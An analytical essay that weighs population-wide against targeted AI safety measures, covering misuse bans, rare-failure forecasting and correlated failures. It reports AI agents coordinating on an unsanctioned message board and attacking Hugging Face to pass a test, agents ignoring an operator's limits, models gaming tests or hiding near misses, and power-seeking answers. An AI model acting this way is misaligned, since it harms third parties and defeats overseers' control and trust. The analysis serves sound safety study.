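None of these measurements shows whether fewer people are hurting themselves. OpenAI counts replies that miss its standard, and outside testers use simulated users who can't come to harm. A better reply may not change what someone does. Nepal and colleagues note that when people search online about suicide and see a crisis line number, only a minority call it. They add that programmes to encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but, on average, not behaviour.

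Chatbots may also prevent some harm, which a count of bad replies leaves out. Peart and colleagues report a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, so subtracting one percentage from another doesn't give the overall effect.

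Measuring that effect would be difficult even for a company with a billion users. Suppose 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent, and 1 in 1,000 of them would die by suicide within a year. If a randomly chosen half used a better model that prevented 10% of those deaths, about 540 people in that group would die, compared with about 600 in the other. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, even if the model made no difference. The company would also have to find out who had died, which its logs don't record, and it could hardly justify making half of these people wait a year for a model it believed to be safer.

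A developer could more easily find out whether people in distress contact a helpline, tell a friend or feel safer the next day by asking those who agree to take part. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) found in *Alignment Plausibility* that developers rarely monitor psychological outcomes systematically after release, except to detect acute risks. They also argue that developers have focused more on the most visible harms than on slower ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Those slower harms develop over weeks or months, so a test that scores a single conversation would miss them even if every reply met the developer's standard.

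## Does acting against dangerous users and uses prevent most misuse?

Most of the bad outcomes discussed so far were unintended, but misuse requires somebody who wants to defraud, spy on or hack other people. Few chatbot users want to do any of these things, so nearly all deliberate misuse should come from a small group. In the break-even rule, *S*, the share of harm that comes from the high-risk group, could therefore be close to 100%. A population strategy that made the model less capable would mostly inconvenience people who had no intention of misusing it.

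Attackers respond to what a company does. A banned fraudster can open a new account or switch to another company's model, whereas heart disease doesn't move to patients whom a doctor forgot to screen. Attackers also hide, so the ones a company can find may account for much less of the harm than all users with bad intentions do.

### How concentrated is misuse?

A few people can do a lot of damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in Hunan, China, who used AI agents against about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. In another case, one subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360.

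Ezra and Zhang (2026) cite an even larger case in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter. According to the security company GreyNoise, one operator used a few hundred AI agents to break into 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of those organisations were schools. The agents ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid, so the harm may have spread further than the operator intended.

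These cases don't show that a few people are responsible for most misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that it selected the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. Suppose ten notorious scammers each defraud 1,000 people, while 50,000 petty scammers defraud one person each. A report on notable cases would feature the ten, who account for only 17% of the victims. So Rose's axiom could hold among people who misuse AI even though it fails for users as a whole.

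Counts of banned accounts also don't show whether bans prevent most misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The totals include accounts banned for breaching the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, so a student doing homework in an unsupported country could add one to the count, just as a spy would. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement.

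Counting accounts instead of people can also make misuse look more widely spread than it is. If one operator has 900 banned accounts and 100 other people have one each, the operator holds 90% of the accounts, but an analyst who couldn't link them would count 1,000 separate offenders.

Neither the ban totals nor the selected cases measure how concentrated misuse is. To measure this, a company would have to link accounts that belong to the same operator, estimate the harm each operator caused and publish, for example, the share of harm caused by the worst 1% of operators. Even then, the figure would leave out operators the company never caught, who are probably the most careful.

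### What a ban removes

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

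OpenAI doesn't allow people in Russia to use its models. The operators got around this with VPNs, which can hide a user's location. The restriction had therefore kept out people who obeyed it or didn't know how to avoid it, but not these operators.

The bans also took away only part of what the operations relied on. Much of the Russian front's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Losing it may have been inconvenient, but they could still pay researchers and write their own reports. OpenAI thought the operations closely resembled those from before AI.

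Acting late also limits the benefit. The first Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, about 15 months later. If the operation would otherwise have continued at the same pace for two years in total, a ban after 15 months could have prevented at most three eighths of its articles. The attacker GreyNoise described went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours, so a weekly review of suspicious accounts would have come far too late.

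Some banned operators return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after earlier action against it. The operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models, and OpenAI was increasingly finding attackers who used several models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that OpenAI had banned another cluster of pro-Russian accounts about six weeks before the October 2026 bans. Repeated bans could mean that bans aren't deterring anyone, or just that OpenAI keeps looking for such accounts.

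The calculation therefore needs one more quantity. If bans stop accounts that produce a fraction *q* of all misuse, and their owners resume a fraction *d* of that misuse elsewhere, the bans prevent

*q* × (1 − *d*)

of the total. For example, bans that stop 60% of misuse will prevent only 20% if the operators resume two thirds of it with new accounts or other tools. A company that counted only the misuse it could still see on its own service might record the full 60%.

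Working out *d* takes more than the number of bans. It takes evidence about what the same operators did afterwards, which one company can rarely collect by itself. Companies can make a ban more useful by acting on what they learn from the investigation, which can lead to a safeguard that applies to everyone. Anthropic says that it used what it learned from each operation to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

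### Finding the trustworthy few

A company can also reverse the high-risk strategy by restricting a dangerous capability for everybody and then looking for people who should have it, instead of looking for dangerous users and banning them. Anthropic does this by restricting Fable, the public version of its most capable model, and making organisations apply for Mythos.

Vetting applicants can leave fewer attackers with access than banning attackers does, but it can also exclude many legitimate users. Suppose a service's users include 1,000 attackers and 20,000 professionals who need the restricted capability for their work. If the company gives everyone full access and bans 90% of the attackers, 100 attackers keep it. If the company instead vets applicants, approving 60% of the professionals and 1% of the attackers, only ten attackers have full access, but 8,000 professionals don't. An attacker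 the company doesn't recognise keeps full access under the first system, but has to apply and pass the vetting to get it under the second.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the capability can do. Denying 8,000 people help with spreadsheets to stop 90 petty vandals would be absurd, but greatly inconveniencing biologists would be justified if it stopped 90 people from getting expert help with a biological weapon. Shutting out professionals can also reduce safety, because security researchers use the same skills as criminals to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them.

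Only one case in Anthropic's threat report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train another model. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but it is weak evidence. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the introduction of Claude Mythos Preview to April 2026, so models of this class existed for only about half of the period the report covers. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it notices.

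Vetting also depends on attackers lacking an equally good alternative. Once someone else publicly releases a model with the same capability, vetting mainly inconveniences the professionals who must go through it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make the model less dangerous, whoever used it, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. The model is *open-weight*, which means that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run a copy. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considered the company's account of how it removed the material unusually frank for a product launch.

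Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

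This is a good comparison of its kind because Moonshot trained versions with and without the cuts. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over that predecessor.

One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 that nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Leaving attack material out of the training data wouldn't stop a model from learning how software works, and K3.1 Pro also inherited whatever K3 had already learned. A company that removed all the relevant skill might have a model that programmers didn't want.

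An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, which did better on the test than the released version of Kimi. If these were the only open models available, the cuts would have lowered the best available score from 90.5% to 85.7%, half as much as they lowered Kimi's own score. The best available score would fall further if DeepSeek made the same cuts. A population strategy needs to cover all the models attackers can choose from, and one company controls only its own models.

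Still, a developer that intends to publish a model's weights has good reason to act before release. A ban works because the model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and refuse requests. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs no account and can train their copy further, perhaps on the material that the developer removed. The developer can't see what they do with the model, withdraw it or replace it with a safer version. GreyNoise's attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so closing accounts at the leading American companies would not have stopped the attack.

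### Deepfakes since 2017

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people, provide a longer record of what happens when anyone can download the tools. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They asked when the risk changed and whether laws or company policies had reduced it.

The researchers first estimated how many incidents to expect each month. They measured exposure by the number of stars, which work like bookmarks, that people had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave older stars less weight. They also allowed for public interest, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". Their measure of excess risk was the difference between actual and expected incidents, in standard deviations (σ). They then used an algorithm to look for lasting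 changes in average excess risk.

It found the main break in March 2022. Excess risk was below its mean before then and averaged 0.43σ above it over the next 43 months. Recorded incidents rose from about 0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it. The researchers conclude that deepfakes had become a persistent problem with no structural recovery.

They then compared excess risk before and after 22 laws, policies and other events, using three months on each side. They also grouped some events into waves and compared six months on each side. The *p*-values below allow for the number of comparisons:

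| Event or wave | Date | Change in excess risk | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77σ | 0.006 |
| Wave of early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00σ | 0.007 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78σ | 0.002 |
| Wave of technical standards and the proposed EU AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12σ | 0.007 |
| Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44σ | 0.288 |
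| Wave of labelling rules on platforms | March 2024 | −0.16σ | 0.378 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29σ | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues infer that action works when it reaches a chokepoint, such as a platform that people need in order to spread a deepfake. Broad frameworks had no detectable effect or coincided with rising risk, and the researchers attribute this to the frameworks' inability to reach anonymous users around the world. The idea is plausible, because Uber could suspend its whole self-driving fleet after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, whereas nobody can recall software that thousands of people have already copied.

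The figures give this idea little support, though. In 2020 the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At a steady 0.25 a month, 47% of three-month periods would have no incidents, so the large fall around TikTok's update could reflect a difference of only one or two incidents. In months without any, the measure could fall only because people searched for "deepfake" more often. A policy on one platform is also unlikely to explain a sudden drop in press reports from everywhere.

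Other platform policies don't fit the pattern. Facebook's January 2020 ban on many deepfakes was part of the wave of policies that coincided with a rise. The labelling rules that YouTube, Meta and TikTok introduced in 2024 together had no detectable effect.

The apparently perverse effects are no more convincing. The March 2022 break falls within six months of the second wave, so the comparison for that wave may have picked up the break rather than any effect of technical standards. The researchers say that both significant rises among the waves fit an existing upward trend. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions applied only in February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, so a three-month comparison in August 2024 came too early to test them.

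Even the finding of 43 months of elevated risk depends on the method. The researchers divided the series into three periods because that division was the most stable as they varied the algorithm's settings. When they allowed five periods, excess risk from February to September 2025 was only 0.05σ above average, although incidents had reached their highest rate yet, 13.2 a month. The number of GitHub stars had grown so much that the model predicted more incidents. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky relative to use.

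GitHub stars don't measure how many deepfakes people make, and many people use commercial apps unrelated to these projects. The paper suggests that the release of tools called Roop and FaceFusion caused the break in March 2022, but its own appendix credits Roop with an explosion of interest in 2023. Because of these problems and the usual biases of press-based records, the study is a poor test of what reduces deepfakes, though it is a reasonable account of when reports of them became common.

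### Rules that single out some systems

Regulators also use a high-risk strategy, but most target systems rather than people. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and on general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

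These rules spare most companies the cost of compliance, and they make sense if the worst harms come from the systems they cover. As with a medical risk score, how much harm they can prevent depends on how much occurs outside the group they cover. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident reporting framework, but that doesn't show what share of the harm those deployments cause. If 90% of use were outside the regulated group, use inside it would have to be more than nine times as harmful on average for the regulated systems to account for most of the harm.

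Researchers could estimate this share by sorting the entries in an incident database by which rules would have applied to each system. They would need to weight the entries by severity, because a threshold for the most powerful models is meant to prevent a few terrible events and could be set correctly even if it missed 95% of recorded incidents.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however, and attackers don't always need the strongest model. The misuse in Anthropic's threat report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, almost never its most capable class. Attackers can also look for systems that the rules don't cover. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring program can't choose a different system, so targeted regulation may work better against accidents and bias than against deliberate misuse.

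### Making attacks less harmful

If attackers can always find a capable model, it may be better to protect the people and organisations they attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society shouldn't rely only on training models to behave well and keeping them away from dangerous users. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them.

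Repairing software is the clearest example. A flaw in a common programming language exposes every organisation that uses it. Hendrix and Faler mention one found in November 2026 in Java, which about 90% of *Fortune* 500 companies use. Fixing such a flaw protects an organisation against every attacker who would have exploited it, whether they use Claude, Kimi or no AI. This avoids much of the displacement that weakens bans, though attackers can still look for another flaw.

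But defenders are struggling to keep up. By 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that Mythos had found. Outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies suggest that hurried repairs are breaking systems. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

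Attackers can act within days of a flaw becoming public. The campaign that hit 395 organisations exploited flaws that had become public four days earlier. Ezra and Zhang report that in October 2026, attempts to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP began 12 hours before a fix was available.

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose a fix is available immediately and every organisation has the same chance of installing it each day. If the average wait is *m* days, the share of organisations still exposed after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*m*).

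| Average wait for the fix | Still exposed after 4 days | Still exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 88% | 37% |
| 7 days | 56% | 1.4% |

Repairing flaws four times as fast leaves most organisations exposed to an attack on the fourth day, but it would protect nearly everyone if something delayed attackers until the thirtieth. Restrictions on access can therefore make resilience more effective even if attackers eventually get round them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

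Resilience is a weaker answer when the harm is severe and preparation takes years. Hospitals can't prepare for a new pathogen within a week, and building the capacity to detect outbreaks and make vaccines quickly requires money and institutions that may not exist when somebody gains the ability to start an outbreak. For such misuse, keeping the capability from a few dangerous people may be worthwhile even if it heavily burdens everyone else and works for only a few years.

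## Does the reasoning hold for rare, catastrophic failures?

Rose's argument relies on counting roughly similar cases that happen separately. A catastrophic AI failure, such as an agent shutting down a power grid, doesn't fit this description well. It might do more harm than all other failures combined, and thousands of copies of one model might take part in it. There may also be no earlier cases to compare it with.

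### Counting harm instead of failures

The usual way to deal with unequal cases is to replace the number of failures with *expected harm*. For each type of use,

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average harm per failure,

and the total is the sum over all types. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million runs a year, and in 10,000 of them the agent has access to a critical system such as a power grid:

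| Runs | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures | Damage per failure | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a critical system | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| All others | 9,990,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | $100 | $1 million |

An update that cuts every risk by 20% would prevent about 2,000 failures a year. Requiring a person to approve each step of the critical runs would prevent only 0.09 failures a year, or one every 11 years, if it stopped 90% of the failures in those runs. But the approvals would prevent $90 million of expected damage, and the update only $20 million. The break-even rule still works if *S* is the critical runs' share of expected harm, which is 99%. The update would have to cut every risk by 89% to prevent as much expected damage as the approvals.

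A small change in the assumptions reverses the choice again. Suppose each ordinary run also has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a billion dollars of damage, perhaps because the agent finds a way into somebody else's system. That adds about one disaster a year. The update would now prevent about $220 million of expected damage, while the approvals would still prevent $90 million. Rose's axiom would hold for disasters, since ordinary runs would produce ten out of every eleven. The company would find it very hard to tell whether ordinary runs carried this risk, because a test of 10,000 of them would almost certainly contain no disaster either way.

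Expected harm is also the same for a guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. Many people would pay more to avoid the gamble, especially if nobody could undo the damage or learn from it. Giving extra weight to such outcomes favours whichever measure protects better against disasters, but a developer still has to know what would cause them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

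*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of failures that never occur in testing. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 99,999 times and answer it once. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Trying a query once shows only whether it produced the behaviour that time. But the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular answer, even one far too rare to observe by repeated sampling, from the probabilities that the model gives each successive piece of text.

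The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries grows. If *p* is that probability, the quantity −log *p* tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
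| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | 1 |

Someone who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see only refusals, but could still forecast that a launch with 100,000 queries would include one with a one-in-ten chance of getting a dangerous answer. The researchers plotted the ten highest results on a suitable scale, fitted a straight line to them and extended it. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, but doesn't guarantee one.

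To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a few as the evaluation and others as the deployment. With 900 queries in the evaluation and 90,000 in the deployment, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set-ups, forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time, because the many harmless queries largely determined its forecasts for the few dangerous ones.

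Rose's axiom can also hold for rare, catastrophic failures. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one gets such an answer is 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a dangerous answer. In that case, a filter that blocked only the most effective queries would leave most of the danger in place.

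They also forecast whether some system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by about five percentage points on average, or 14 when no prompt in the evaluation had made the model prefer the bad answer. A model may act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption no longer holds when attackers learn from failed attempts or customers find new uses for a model.

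*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to reliably predict the worst results among the other 70%. But the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put some version of almost every request in both parts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a failure that only one prompt in 100 million triggers. Testers who tried a million prompts would most likely never see it, but ten billion prompts in real use would trigger it about 100 times. Extrapolation cannot help if common prompts carry no information about how the model handles the rare ones. The researchers applied the 2025 method to real prompts labeled toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast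 was too low for all eleven models.

Their remedy was to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that the riskiest cases in a small sample would predict the riskiest cases in a large one, while discouraging training from doing this by making the model more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. This population-level strategy is unusual because it changes the whole risk distribution partly to make its upper end easier to predict. A gentler version of the training also improved forecasts for the toxic prompts from real users, though by much less. So far the researchers have tried the method only on fairly small models.

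OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour will be by simulating a deployment with realistic prompts. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), these estimates also become less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

### When copies fail together

An expected number of failures can conceal very different dangers. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

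1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If all million copies fail together or not at all, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all fail. In an intermediate case, a trigger, such as a piece of news that every copy reads, appears on one day in 1,000 and gives each copy a one-in-1,000 chance of failing.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
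| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Average number when any occur | 1.6 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of more than ten | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the three cases have the same expected harm. But a city can cope with one crashed delivery robot a day much more easily than with a million on the same afternoon. If the harm from *k* simultaneous failures grows as *k*², expected harm is 2 in the independent case, about 1,000 with the shared trigger and a million in the all-or-none case.

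Identical copies doing identical work have no high-risk group, so a developer has to change the model or limit what the copies can do at the same time. Running two unrelated models, each on half a million machines, would also help. If each model had a one-in-a-million chance of failing everywhere it ran, the expected number of failures would still be one. The chance of some mass failure would double, but the chance of losing all million machines at once would fall to one in a trillion. But models from different companies can share errors, which would reduce the benefit.

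Dependence also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the million copies run for ten weeks without a failure. If failures are independent, this gives ten million separate trials, and the company can be 95% confident that the weekly risk per copy is below about three in ten million. If all the copies fail together, there have been only ten trials, and the weekly risk could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

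METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, was more confident in the conclusions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) because the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent failures of any kind, but much weaker evidence against a failure that needs an unusual trigger, however many people used the model during those weeks.

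### Agents that influence one another

Copies of a model can also fail together because they communicate. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

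Looking for a case-level explanation by comparing the 700 with the other 500 on the board would miss what all 1,200 had in common, which is that OpenAI's arrangements for keeping agents apart had not worked. Many of the agents also had tasks that an unintended fault in the test had made impossible. These agents all aimed to get a passing score anyway, and they shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them, which made them think they needed to do more than was necessary. Some of the 500 may simply have finished before the attack began, since the great majority of agents active on the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part.

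Communication then created causes of failure that no agent had by itself. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testing one agent alone, even thousands of times, would not reveal how it behaves when hundreds of others ask for its help.

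Infectious disease is a closer parallel to this than heart disease, and a simple model shows why. If every agent that joins a harmful project brings in *R* others on average, one initial agent leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

participants, provided *R* is below 1. When *R* is 0.9, the total is 10. Halving every agent's chance of being persuaded reduces *R* to 0.45 and the total to 1.8, a fall of 82%. If *R* is above 1, the project keeps growing until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. A population strategy can therefore prevent more failures than its effect on each agent would suggest, just as vaccination protects people who haven't had the vaccine.

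The same dependence makes it hard to estimate a rate from the incident. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 2.3% would have joined the attack, but that share could differ next time. It might be zero if no agent set up a message board.

The three researchers who investigated spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, so they could not repeat the experiment with solvable tasks or proper isolation to find out which of the shared causes were necessary.

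### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how working together changes agents' behaviour. In one, either a single Claude agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

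The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were incompatible because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those 28 meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

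Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

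The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Then they estimated how much of each difference in safety remained after allowing for those three behaviours. These are the results for the sepsis task, averaged across models:

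| Change from the ordinary team | Increase in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 62% |

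On this task, most of the gap between teams and single agents was statistically associated with a failure to check and repair the whole program. The researchers did not randomly assign which agents would test or fix anything, so this does not establish cause. The AI model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run ended, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

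The evidence that a safety lead helps is stronger, because the researchers changed the team's structure directly. The lead was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any part of it. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did having them review each other's code. The most reliable measure combined the lead with the document, which seemed to work by making agents more cautious. All the models came from Anthropic, so the same measures may work less well with other companies' models.

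The components of a single product can combine to cause harm in a similar way. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. An auditor who tested each component separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

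### Do near misses warn of disasters?

If disasters are too rare to study, we can study *near misses* instead, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains that he believes luck is part of the reason Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If so, Anthropic's smaller incidents may have the same causes that could lead to a larger one.

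The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 supports this approach and shows that even near misses need a comparison group. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the rockets because rubber seals had not worked properly in the cold. Seals had already been damaged on seven of the 24 earlier flights, so NASA had several warnings of the problem that caused the disaster. The presidential commission that investigated found no clear link with temperature when it looked only at the flights with seal damage, but the link appeared when it included the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

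The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, supports the opposite view. The refinery's managers had paid close attention to personal injuries, such as falls, and the injury rate had improved. An independent panel led by James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Falls and explosions have largely different causes, so preventing one does little to prevent the other.

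For AI, this makes the cause of a minor failure more informative than the number of such failures. An agent that finishes a harmless task by using a password it was not given may have the same disregard for limits that would matter in a disaster. We probably learn less about that danger from a chatbot that praises a bad poem. Suppose only a tenth of possible disasters would begin with the same cause as a company's near misses. Then halving the near misses by weakening that cause would prevent about 5% of disasters, even though the company would record a 50% improvement.

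Near misses can also become less common because a model has learned to hide them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or taught it to do well on the tests. A developer that trains a model until its near misses disappear may therefore lose its best source of warnings while the danger remains.

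### What one event can teach

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

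Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few serious accidents despite being complex and fast-moving. People in these organisations readily report small errors and treat them as signs of larger problems. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. The safety lead in the agent teams was similarly free to step in wherever a problem arose.

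The two schools disagree about how far organisations can prevent accidents, but both give reasons for studying single events closely. A detailed reconstruction may show that an accident came from an unexpected interaction, which a table that records one cause per accident will miss. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz added that organisations can learn more from one event by examining many aspects of it, listening to people who interpret it differently, and asking what could easily have happened instead.

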